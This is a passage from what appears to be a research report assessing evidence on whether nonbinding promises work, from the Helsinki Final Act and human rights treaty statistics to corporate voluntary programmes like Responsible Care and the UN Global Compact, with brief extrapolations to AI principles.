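The political scientist Daniel Thomas has made the best-known argument that the Final Act mattered. He set it out in *The Helsinki accords and political change in Eastern Europe*, a chapter in the 1999 book that introduced the spiral model, and then at length in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001). Thomas argues that the Final Act made human rights a legitimate subject in relations between East and West, so a government could no longer dismiss all criticism as meddling. That encouraged independent groups to form and justified their ties with sympathetic activists and officials in the West. With this support, the groups could challenge governments that had long monopolised political life.

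Thomas argues against the realist view of international relations, which holds that states pursue power and interest and that norms have little effect on them. He does not claim that the Final Act brought down communism by itself, and he accepts that its effect was stronger and lasted longer in some countries than in others.

He draws on official and private documents and on dozens of interviews with officials and activists from both sides. The interviews are good evidence of how people understood what they were doing, but people who helped win a historic victory may later give too much credit to the text they had campaigned with. The KGB's reports are harder to discount. In 1976, without knowing how events would turn out, Andropov complained that the Moscow group was trying to cast doubt on Soviet sincerity about Helsinki. His complaint is strong evidence that the Final Act gave activists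 something their government found awkward to answer.

There is weaker evidence that Soviet dissidents would have done nothing without the Helsinki Final Act. They had formed human rights groups, including a Human Rights Committee, before it was signed in 1975. The Act gave foreign governments a continuing reason to respond to the dissidents, and gave the dissidents a deadline for preparing their evidence.

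The new standard was also less foreign than Thomas's account implies. Richardson-Little, Dietz and Mark point out in *New Perspectives on Socialism and Human Rights in East Central Europe* that communist governments had claimed for years to offer a superior form of human rights. By the end of 1975, most of them, including the Soviet Union, had also ratified the two main binding UN human rights covenants. Activists could therefore hold these governments to promises they had made repeatedly, some of them in law. This makes Helsinki an imperfect test of what nonbinding promises can do. But the covenants had not produced a comparable movement by themselves, which suggests that the review meetings and foreign allies mattered more than the legal status of the text.

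### Rival explanations

The historian Timothy Garton Ash calls the transforming power of the CSCE a "Helsinki myth" constructed afterwards. He attributes the revolutions to economic and social conditions inside the communist countries and to the courage of their opposition movements, and gives Western policy a secondary role at most.

Economic decline also mattered. Loth argues that the Polish government granted an amnesty to political prisoners in 1986 because it urgently needed Western credit, and that East Germany relaxed its travel rules in 1987 for the same reason. This only partly conflicts with Thomas's explanation. The historian Douglas Selvage, whose research Pap also reviews, found that the security services had crushed organised dissent across most of the bloc by 1980–82. But they could not silence the dissidents' Western supporters, and the bloc's governments depended on Western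 trade. On this reading, Western lenders and governments were the enforcing third party, and they took their demands from the Final Act.

The Soviet Union might have faced pressure over human rights even without the Helsinki Final Act. The US Congress had already tied trade benefits for the Soviet Union to freer emigration in the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which became law seven months before the Helsinki summit. It is hard to say how much the Final Act added to such pressure.

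Gorbachev's choices are the most serious difficulty for a strong version of Thomas's claim, as events in Latvia illustrate. In June 1987 a Latvian group called Helsinki-86 organised a gathering in Riga to commemorate people Stalin had deported. Seventeen US senators had told Gorbachev beforehand that they would treat his response as a test of his new policy of openness. About 1,000 people took part, largely undisturbed. Police had arrested Orlov ten years earlier, although he too had a Helsinki group and supporters in Washington. The Final Act was the same in both years, but the government had changed. Silke Berndsen, who describes the Latvian events in Peter and Wentker, adds that Helsinki-86 was really a national independence movement using the CSCE's name for protection and publicity.

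Loth concludes that the CSCE did not lead directly to the revolutions of 1989. Mass movements succeeded only after Gorbachev made it known in 1988 that he would not hold the bloc together by force. Helsinki may still have influenced Gorbachev's circle. Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who later became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, wrote in his diary that he was astonished by the number of political prisoners given in Andropov's 1975 briefing. Loth thinks that Gorbachev came to see that his government would be judged by the rights it had endorsed. But a few officials' changes of mind are difficult to trace to one document.

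Comparing countries does not settle the matter either. Polish activists concentrated on defending workers. East Germany had almost no Helsinki groups until 1985, but applications to emigrate rose sharply after its citizens learned of the Final Act. These governments all signed the same text on the same day, so the differences must come from local conditions, such as the strength of the opposition or the nearness of West Germany. Albania refused to take part in the CSCE, and its one-party rule still ended in 1990. But it was among the last to change, and Albanians had watched their neighbours' governments fall, so its case does not show what would have happened in a Europe without Helsinki.

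The evidence is strongest for the early links in Thomas's causal chain, in which the Final Act helped activists to organise and gave their foreign allies regular occasions to press their case. The evidence is much weaker that this pressure changed how governments treated their citizens before 1985, and how much the Final Act contributed to the collapse of communism remains uncertain.

### What carries over to other promises

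The Helsinki documents show in detail how a government can sign a promise it means to ignore and then spend years answering for it, but one case cannot show how often that happens. Scholars study Helsinki because communism fell. A historian writing in 1983, with Orlov in a labour camp and the Moscow group gone, would have had good reason to call the Final Act a failure. Other promises did fail. Daniel Fried, a former American ambassador to Poland, recalls in the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* that Stalin agreed to a Declaration on Liberated Europe at Yalta in 1945, and that its words proved meaningless in practice.

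The most important feature of the Helsinki process to look for in other nonbinding promises is probably the link to benefits that the signatory wanted and had not yet fully received. Soviet leaders put up with embarrassment at Madrid because they hoped for a disarmament conference. An AI company that writes its own safety framework usually has no such bargain to protect.

The second feature is a schedule of reviews. The Belgrade meeting achieved little beyond setting a date for the Madrid meeting, but Helsinki Watch raised money and planned its reports around that date. The third is allies whom the signatory cannot arrest, dismiss or otherwise silence, and who can reach someone with power over the signatory.

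Finally, the text has to be public so that anyone can use its promises, including people its drafters never had in mind. In the United States, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People used the human rights commitments that the government was promoting abroad to demand action on racial discrimination at home, and campaigners for looser immigration laws cited the Final Act's provisions on reuniting families.

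## Statistical studies of governments' human rights commitments

Case studies tend to give a more hopeful picture of human rights promises than statistical studies do, as Emilie Hafner-Burton and James Ron discussed in *Seeing Double* (2009). This is probably partly because researchers choose cases like Helsinki, where a promise seemed to have an effect, while statistical studies cover as many countries as the data allow, including those where a promise came to nothing.

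Most of this research concerns UN human rights treaties, which legally bind the governments that ratify them but are weakly enforced. UN committees comment on governments' reports but cannot punish anyone, and other states rarely do. If such a treaty has no effect, a nonbinding text with equally weak enforcement would probably do no better. A treaty's success is weaker evidence about nonbinding texts, because part of it may come from courts that can apply the treaty as law.

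### Treaties and repression

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, used data on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's share of seats in parliament in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified the treaties usually had better records than others, but they might have had better records without ratifying. Hathaway therefore controlled for each country's wealth, population, wars, level of democracy, previous year's rating and other factors. She then tested whether countries that had ratified had better or worse ratings than these factors would predict.

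For treaties open to every country, ratification usually made no statistically significant difference to human rights records, meaning chance could easily account for any gap. The exceptions were the Genocide and Torture Conventions, whose members had worse records than predicted. Both exceptions depended on whether Hathaway controlled for lasting differences between countries. The genocide result was significant only when she did, and the torture result only when she did not. The Inter-American torture treaty was associated with more recorded torture with or without that control.

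Full democracies did somewhat better. Their ratings were better than predicted in three of eight comparisons and worse in two, both on torture. But most of the good results disappeared when Hathaway included countries that were less fully democratic. Her method mainly shows the direction of an effect, not its size. Where she does give a size, it is small. In full democracies, each year since ratifying the treaty on women's political rights lowered the predicted share of men in parliament by about 0.04 percentage points.

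Hathaway suggests that ratification can relieve pressure for reform. A government that joins a treaty takes on a duty and announces a position, and where nobody checks its conduct, it can gain credit for the announcement alone. She does not claim that treaties cause abuse. Her comparison of countries that ratified with those that did not could miss a benefit, because campaigners and foreign governments also put pressure on countries that have not ratified. If a treaty strengthened a norm everywhere, both groups would improve and the gap between them might not change.

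Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They rated each government's repression every year on a five-level scale covering murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and counted how many of six core UN treaties it had ratified. To measure each state's links to international civil society, they also counted the international nongovernmental organisations (INGOs) its citizens belonged to. Repression tended to be worse in states that had ratified more treaties and less severe in states whose citizens belonged to more INGOs.

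The table gives their estimates of how likely an otherwise average state was to practise "widespread" repression, the middle level of the scale. A state with strong links had more INGO memberships than three-quarters of the sample.

| Type of state | Links to INGOs | No treaties ratified | Six treaties ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | None | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy | Strong | 14% | 26% |
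| Autocracy | None | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy | Strong | 24% | 37% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this a "paradox of empty promises". They argue that governments ratify for show, but in doing so help to make human rights a standard that campaigners can use against them. Their estimates do not establish the second half of this argument, because their model includes treaties and INGO links as separate influences and does not test whether campaigners achieve more where the government has ratified.

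The estimated harm from treaties also depends on the choice of statistical model. Ratifications and reported repression both rose over the period, possibly without one causing the other. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for changes that affected all countries in a given year, the estimate fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant.

The result for civil society survived this test, but the study counts memberships in all INGOs, whatever their purpose, and a government that is already becoming less repressive may let its citizens join more of them. The result also held when the researchers used INGO memberships from earlier years, which helps to establish which came first. A slow political opening could still have caused both the growth in memberships and the decline in repression.

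### Where ratification seems to help

Eric Neumayer's *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?* (2005) tests whether the effect of ratification depends on how democratic a country is and how strong its civil society is. Neumayer measured civil society strength by participation in international nongovernmental organizations relative to population. Using data up to 2001, he compared countries with their own past in one model and with each other in a second.

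Neumayer found that in a complete autocracy with no civil society, ratifying the Torture Convention was associated with more abuse, but that the relationship became more favourable as democracy and civil society grew stronger. When he compared each country with its own past, a stronger civil society was associated with less abuse only in countries that had ratified. This comes closest of the results here to showing that the treaty text itself helps advocates achieve more than they could by protesting without it.

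However, the civil society result was not significant in his second model, and civil society mattered much less when he used ratings based on US State Department reports instead of Amnesty International's. Not all other treaties followed the pattern. The Inter-American torture treaty was associated with better practices, but the apparent benefit was smaller in more democratic countries.

Simmons found the clearest improvements in countries that were partly democratic or in transition. In those countries, ratifying the Torture Convention was associated with less torture, and ratifying the main treaty on civil and political rights was associated with fairer trials. According to her theory of mobilisation, a treaty adds little in a stable democracy because people already have most of the rights it contains. People in a stable dictatorship have much more to gain, but organising is dangerous and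 unlikely to work. People in partly democratic or transitional countries have both a reason to organise and some chance of success.

Neumayer's results conflict with this less than they seem to. He modeled the effect of ratification as changing steadily as democracy increases, so his results could not show a peak at intermediate levels of democracy.

If Simmons is right, treaties do least for people living under the most repressive governments. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's *Justice Lost* (2007) considers whether such governments need more time to build the capacity for reform and come under the influence of international law. It finds little sign that more time helps, even many years after ratification.

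### Stricter monitors

These studies depend on ratings that researchers derive from annual human rights reports, mostly by Amnesty International and the US State Department. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argues that the organisations writing the reports have become stricter. They have better access to information, look harder for abuses, and count more kinds of conduct as abuse. A country could therefore get the same rating in 1980 and 2000 even though its government had become less violent.

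Suppose a government tortured 200 people in one year and monitors learned of 30 percent of the cases, so they recorded 60. Twenty years later the government tortured 150 people, but monitors learned of 60 percent and recorded 90. Torture fell by a quarter, but recorded cases rose by half. If the government had ratified the Torture Convention between those years, researchers using a statistical model could easily attribute the recorded increase to the treaty.

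Fariss built a model that estimates each government's underlying respect for human rights from several sources and allows the standard behind the annual reports to change over time. Records of mass killings, which researchers compile and revise later, help anchor the estimates. Fariss (2017) used these corrected scores in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* and found that countries that ratified UN treaties, including the Torture Convention, showed more respect for human rights. Earlier studies had reported a negative relationship, but with the corrected scores it was positive under a variety of measures and models.

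This also helps to explain why Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's negative result weakened once they controlled for changes common to all countries in a given year. If monitors became stricter towards all countries at about the same time, that adjustment would remove some of the distortion. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had also checked for a reporting problem by comparing State Department reports on a random sample of 15 countries three years before ratification, in the year of ratification and three years after. They found no systematic increase in the attention paid to torture. But this check could miss a standard that tightened gradually over decades for members and non-members alike.

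Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, object that the improvement depends on the assumptions in Fariss's model. The model gives a lot of weight to rare mass killings such as genocides, and much less to torture and political imprisonment, which are far more common. A world with fewer massacres and just as much torture could therefore appear to be improving. Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, defends both the changing standard and the use of data on killings.

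Later evidence supports one part of Fariss's argument. In *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023) used machine learning to analyse the text of human rights reports and found substantial bias in the scores. They also ran an experiment on the people who turn reports into scores, and found no evidence that these scorers caused the bias. Arnon and colleagues conclude that it enters when organisations monitor abuses and write the reports. This bias makes the old finding that treaties do harm hard to trust. The study does not settle how much weight mass killings should have, so the size of any benefit from treaties remains uncertain.

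### Why countries ratify

Better measurement does not solve the problem of selection. A reformist government might come to power, ratify the Torture Convention and dismiss the worst police chiefs in the same year. The treaty would then appear to have reduced torture even if the government would have dismissed the chiefs without it.

Comparing a country with its own past, as Neumayer did, controls for differences between countries that never change, such as geography or colonial history, but not for the arrival of the reformist government. To control for that, researchers need an instrument, something that affects whether a country ratifies but has no other connection with how it treats its citizens. Hathaway could not find one and acknowledged that selection might explain her results. Simmons used features such as the difficulty of a country's ratification procedure and how many of its neighbours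 had already ratified. The procedure is a reasonable choice, but neighbours' ratifications are more doubtful because democratisation can spread through a region and affect both ratification and torture.

A dispute over a commitment to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how much results can depend on the method. Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. Simmons studied 133 countries and found in 2000 that those that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein replied that the countries that accepted it were largely those already prepared to comply. Once she modelled the decision to accept, most of the effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had accepted with similar countries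 that had not, and still found an effect.

Even if the effect is real, Article VIII has advantages that human rights treaties lack. Hathaway points out that information about compliance is readily available. A country that breaks its commitment also risks losing international business, so markets act as a third-party enforcer.

Chilton and Posner (2018) warn that the positive findings on human rights treaties may be fragile too. They compare them to economists' long-standing finding that richer countries were more democratic. Economists had inferred that wealth caused democracy, but the relationship disappeared once researchers controlled for lasting differences between countries. Studies might likewise credit human rights treaties with trends that began before anyone signed them. Together, the studies make it plausible that ratification helps under favourable political conditions, but they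 do not reliably estimate how much.

### Shaming and ranking

Other studies look at what happens when outsiders criticise a government. The selection problem is severe here, because critics choose governments that are behaving badly. If abuse continues afterwards, shaming can look useless or even harmful, although the abuse might have become worse without it.

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) followed 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and counted criticism by the UN, Amnesty International and the Western news media. Governments often improved political rights after being criticized, for instance by holding elections, but they rarely reduced killing and torture, and some increased them. One explanation is that leaders can pass an electoral law more easily than they can control local police. Another is that some governments used violence to offset their concessions, for example by intimidating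 voters in the elections they had agreed to hold. An advocate who tracked only the promised reform would have counted those cases as successes.

Amanda Murdie and David Davis found a more encouraging result in *Shaming and Blaming* (2012), using data on the activities of more than 400 human rights organisations. Shaming by these organisations was associated with better human rights practices, but only when human rights groups were also working inside the country or when other governments, organisations or individuals added pressure. This result fits the boomerang pattern better than the idea that embarrassment is enough. Local groups can supply evidence and keep up the pressure after foreign journalists lose interest. However, governments that tolerate these groups may also be more willing to reform.

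Rankings apply similar pressure at regular intervals. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Simmons studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which places countries in tiers by their efforts against it. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime after they appeared in the report, and harsh grades added to the pressure. Countries in the lowest tier can lose some American aid, but Kelley and Simmons argue that sanctions do not explain the whole effect, because countries also responded to being put on the watch list, which carries no penalty. Still, the US government is an unusually powerful critic, and a country on the watch list has reason to worry about falling to the tier below. Kelley and Simmons also measured whether countries passed a law, which a government can do without enforcing it.

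### The Universal Periodic Review

The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) provides evidence on nonbinding commitments. Every few years, other governments examine the human rights record of each of the 193 UN member states, through a working group of the 47 members of the UN Human Rights Council. The reviewing governments make recommendations, which the state can accept or decline, and the next review covers its progress. Accepting a recommendation creates no new legal duty, although many repeat duties the state already has under treaties.

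*Ten years of the Universal Periodic Review* (University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2016) reports that governments had made nearly 50,000 recommendations by 2016 and that states had fully or partly implemented about half of them. This is a measure of compliance, so it doesn't show that the recommendations caused the reforms, some of which were probably under way before anyone recommended them. "Partly implemented" can also cover very small changes.

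States also influence how demanding their own commitments are. McMahon (2016), in *Evolution Not Revolution*, analysed the first two rounds of reviews and concluded that the process was gaining some influence, partly because governments want to look good in front of each other. He also found that many recommendations were vague or had little substance. A recommendation to "continue efforts" on women's rights, for example, is easy to accept and almost impossible to break. States are more likely to reject recommendations that demand more. Downs and colleagues would therefore predict a high rate of implementation among the accepted ones even if the review had no effect.

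Research on the Universal Periodic Review has mostly examined who receives, accepts and carries out recommendations. Frazier (2011) tried to score implementation when there was very little quantitative work on it. Schijf (2016), in *Compliance of States with The Universal Periodic Review*, found that acceptance and implementation in the first round were closely related to characteristics of the state, and that powerful states were less willing to accept recommendations. If powerful states can refuse more easily, pressure from other governments will be weakest on the states that would need the most pressure to comply.

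*State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (2019) found that states with worse records receive more recommendations. This is reassuring, because critics had suspected that politics determined which states were criticized, but the study does not show that the recommendations improve anything. The finding also means that a simple comparison would be misleading, because states that receive many recommendations will look worse than others even if every recommendation helps.

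Because every state takes part in the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), there are no non-participants to compare with. A better test would compare similar recommendations to the same government, some accepted and some declined, and check whether the accepted ones led to faster change. Even that comparison would be skewed, because governments would tend to accept whatever they already planned to do. Like the Helsinki process, the UPR sets a fixed date for the next review. UPR Info's *On the road to implementation* (2012) notes that the Human Rights Council decided later rounds should focus on how states had carried out the recommendations they accepted. Local groups therefore know in advance when other governments will be ready to hear that a state has not kept a promise.

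### From treaties to AI principles

None of these studies tests whether adhering to the OECD AI Principles or the UNESCO Recommendation changed a government's AI policy, so they provide only indirect evidence of those texts' effects.

The effects of the UNESCO text would be hard to study statistically because nearly every country adopted it at the same time. With the OECD Principles, researchers can compare adherents with countries that joined later or not at all. But the original adherents were mostly rich democracies, many of which were already writing national AI strategies. A researcher would have to look for specific changes, such as a new duty to assess the government's own algorithms, and check whether they followed adherence sooner than earlier trends would predict.

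The statistics on states support the need for organised advocates more than any of the other five conditions set out earlier. Neumayer, Simmons, and Murdie and Davis all find better results where people can organise, although they measure this in different ways. This finding probably applies to governments' AI promises in countries with a free press and active campaign groups, but it applies less well to secret military or intelligence uses of AI, even in democracies, because advocates may never learn of a breach.

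Some evidence also suggests that breaches need to be visible and that a third party needs to be able to enforce the commitment. The IMF's rule on payments meets both conditions, and the trafficking report publishes its grades and is backed by a government that can withhold aid. The OECD and UNESCO texts give no one comparable power over a government that ignores them.

Simmons's finding about partly democratic countries suggests that a promise helps most where people lack a protection but are free to demand it. In many democracies, citizens can organise but have few specific rights against automated decisions, so an AI principle might add more in a stable democracy than a treaty against torture does. This is an extrapolation, and it assumes that enough people care about automated decisions to campaign about them.

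The statistics are of little use for studying withdrawal from commitments, because governments rarely leave human rights treaties and normally have to give formal notice when they do. Results that depend on a country's political system also do not apply to companies, which have no equivalent of a transition to democracy.

Fariss's correction matters for AI because researchers and journalists now look for AI failures much more actively than when governments and companies signed the first principles, so recorded failures could rise even if conduct improved. Companies that publish test results also give critics more to find than companies that publish nothing. Anyone who compares signatories before and after a pledge, or with less open rivals, has to allow for these differences in scrutiny and disclosure.

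## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes among companies

Researchers can test nonbinding promises better among companies than among governments. In most industries, some companies join a voluntary programme and many do not, and in a few, the law requires both groups to report the same kinds of data about their conduct. The American chemical industry is the best-studied example.

### Responsible Care

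The main trade association for American chemical makers launched Responsible Care in 1989. Public trust in the industry had fallen throughout the decade, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's mistakes hurt careful companies too.

The association made the programme a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. One code required continuing reductions in waste but set no minimum amount. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel persistent offenders, but had not expelled anyone when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether the programme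 worked.

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies in the programme tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and to pollute more for their line of business. Their relative emissions then improved more slowly than those of non-members.

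In a second version of the analysis, King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies and between facilities, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. The membership estimate in that version is based only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. But none of their models showed members improving faster.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. If the association had compared its members' emissions before and after the programme began, the programme would have looked very successful. But after 1990 non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto the companies that had not joined. They also acknowledge that members may have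 reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

These results could still reflect selection if companies that struggled to cut their pollution joined to protect their image. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this by using the fact that whole companies join but individual plants pollute. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuaded Dow Chemical to join, for example, its plant in Louisiana would also enter the programme, for a reason unrelated to that plant's own pollution. For companies with only one plant, the paper uses other predictors of membership, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

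"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" (2013) uses data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to study Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution in the sample fell by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of reductions.

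The method would mislead if pressure in New Jersey caused Dow to clean up all its plants. The estimate also depends on the details of the analysis. In an earlier version of the paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, which measured pollution per employee at 2,735 plants, the estimated average effect was indistinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from a 2 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. In both versions, Responsible Care did not noticeably reduce its members' pollution, but it is less certain that the programme increased it.

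The results for accidents were different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 percent. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was only 0.66. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that pressure from pollution regulators affects whether a company joins but does not directly affect safety at its plants. This is doubtful, because a company under scrutiny for pollution may become more careful about everything. Still, both methods show a benefit, likely in part because an explosion is very expensive for the company, which gave members their own reasons to follow the safety advice, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours.

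The programme also seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after Responsible Care began. Members therefore seem to have gained some of the protection they wanted without cutting their emissions faster than non-members.

### Adding outside auditors

To stop companies from assessing themselves, the association required its members from 2005 to hire independent auditors, who visited headquarters and a sample of facilities. Members had to renew their certificates every three years.

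Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in emissions at members' plants after certification began and subtracts the change at non-members' plants over the same period. They found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied the same method to 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

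Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The association had announced the reform in 2002, so some members may have improved before the auditors arrived, which would make certification look less effective than it was. A statistically insignificant result also does not rule out a small benefit.

The content of the audits probably matters more. Vidovic and colleagues explain that a company had to show it had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress, but the standard did not set a level of emissions. Government rules also covered 75 percent of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, which left less for certification to change.

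King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to inspect each other's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. But the institute had other advantages, including few members and little economic competition between them, so the comparison cannot show how much the regulator contributed. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes draw on the power of campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and also need clear and impartial checks on compliance.

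### ISO 14001 and government programmes

The association modelled its certificates on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization issued in 1996. To receive a certificate, a facility reviews its environmental effects, draws up a plan, assigns responsibility for it and admits outside auditors. Setting this up costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. Like Responsible Care, the standard does not limit how much a facility may pollute.

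Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities, of which 151 had certificates by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in violation of clean air rules. Certified facilities were in violation an average of 11.4 percent of the time and the others 12.5 percent, a difference of about four days a year. This gap is uncertain, because the paper's summary statistics also give 11.4 percent as the average for all facilities. Using a statistical model, however, they estimated that certification reduced time in violation by about 25 days.

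Most of the 25 days therefore come from the model's adjustments. Potoski and Prakash first estimated which facilities were likely to seek a certificate, using their past violations, inspections, size, emissions and neighbourhood. Facilities that inspectors visited often were more likely to join, as were those that complied some of the time rather than always or never. They then compared facilities' later compliance, adjusting for these differences and for unmeasured factors that affect both joining and compliance. In effect, they estimate that certified facilities would have done considerably worse than average without the standard.

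To separate the two decisions, Potoski and Prakash assume that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. They defend this by noting that clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures, not quantities of pollution. But an inspector might still look harder at a heavy polluter. Potoski and Prakash report that the result does not depend on this assumption, but without it the model relies on an assumption about how the unmeasured factors are statistically distributed.

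This study measured compliance with binding law, so it mainly shows that a voluntary standard can help companies obey rules that the government already enforces. In a second paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others. Coglianese and Nash reviewed Potoski and Prakash's later work in *Motivating Without Mandates* (2016) and considered the effects real but small. Certified facilities spent about one week less out of compliance, and their toxic releases improved by an amount that Potoski and Prakash themselves found hard to interpret.

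Voluntary programmes seem to work better on pollution that is easy to see. In *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) compared countries between 1991 and 2005. A 1 percent increase in ISO 14001 adoption was associated with a fall of about 0.064 percent in sulphur dioxide, but with no significant change in a less visible form of water pollution. Potoski and Prakash had expected this difference because regulators and environmental groups concentrate on pollution they can see. As with human rights treaties, adoption may have coincided with other reforms, such as stricter air pollution laws.

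Coglianese and Nash also reviewed programmes that governments run. In the early 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to join its 33/50 programme and cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent and then by 50 percent. One study credited the programme with a reduction of about 28 percent in its first three years. Another found that companies had made most of the cuts before the programme started and joined to take credit for them. In the chemical industry, the benefit disappeared when a researcher excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out anyway under the Montreal Protocol.

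Coglianese and Nash found at best small improvements across the programmes they reviewed, mostly where community pressure was strong and mandatory rules were a real prospect. The EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the 33/50 chemicals before it asked for volunteers. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox" in which the programmes that offer the greatest rewards usually set demanding entry requirements, and few companies join them.

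### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact resembles AI principles more closely than these environmental programmes do. Companies that join endorse broad principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and report on their progress, but nobody audits what they do. The Compact's designers relied on companies learning from each other and gradually adopting the norms.

Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested this by comparing members with non-members among roughly 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010, using several methods to account for why companies join. Members improved on the more superficial measures of human rights and environmental performance, but did worse than non-members on costly and fundamental ones. For example, a company can publish a human rights policy in a few weeks, but dropping an abusive supplier may raise its costs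 for years.

One weakness of the study is that outside ratings of companies depend partly on what critics notice, and joining a UN initiative may attract critics. Another is that a company might join because it expects trouble over its conduct. But members did better on measures that are cheap to improve and worse on expensive ones, which fits decoupling well. These weaknesses explain that pattern less easily, because a general increase in scrutiny would probably not improve a company's superficial scores.

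Membership may nevertheless give advocates a way to press companies. Among the world's largest multinationals, Global Compact members are more likely than non-members to reply publicly when a human rights organisation puts an allegation to them, and they often mention the Compact in their replies even when it has little to do with the allegation. A reply gives critics a public statement they can check, although it does not mean the company has changed its conduct.

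### When companies follow through

Other research looks at which companies carry out their commitments. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examined American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Those that had committed to police their own compliance were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were also less likely to follow through.

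The results on surveillance and threats may differ because a company facing a penalty might sign only to escape it, while regular inspections continue after the signing. But regulators do not choose whom to inspect at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of facilities they inspect.

In *Codes in Context* (2015), Toffel, Short and Melissa Ouellet studied codes of conduct that multinational buyers impose on their suppliers. Using factory audits from many countries, they found that suppliers complied better with labour standards where domestic labour law was strict and the press was free, and when their buyers came from countries with wealthy, socially conscious consumers. All the factories were subject to codes, so the study cannot show what would have happened without them. Auditors also miss some abuses. If factories in less free countries hide abuses more successfully,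 the real advantage of a free press is larger than the audits suggest.

Companies that report on themselves can mislead without stating anything false. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), Christopher Marquis, Toffel and Yanhua Zhou studied 4,750 public companies based in 45 countries, looking for those that disclosed many of their environmental impacts but left out the most harmful ones. A company that reports eight of its ten pollutants appears open, but readers learn little if the other two cause 90 percent of the damage. More damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, especially in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms. The researchers had to estimate the damage that companies did not report, so errors in those estimates affect the results. Coglianese and Nash give a similar example from an American government register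 of greenhouse gases, where some participants reported reductions while their total emissions rose.

### The OECD Guidelines and their complaints procedure

Unlike the programmes above, the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises give outsiders a formal way to complain to a government about a broken promise. The Guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies and are separate from the OECD AI Principles. Companies do not sign them and no court enforces them, but every adhering government must maintain a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints.

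A complaint usually runs as follows:

1. A union, campaign group, community or other interested party submits a complaint that a company has not followed the Guidelines.
2. The contact point makes an initial assessment of whether the issue deserves further examination. It does not decide at this stage whether the company did anything wrong.
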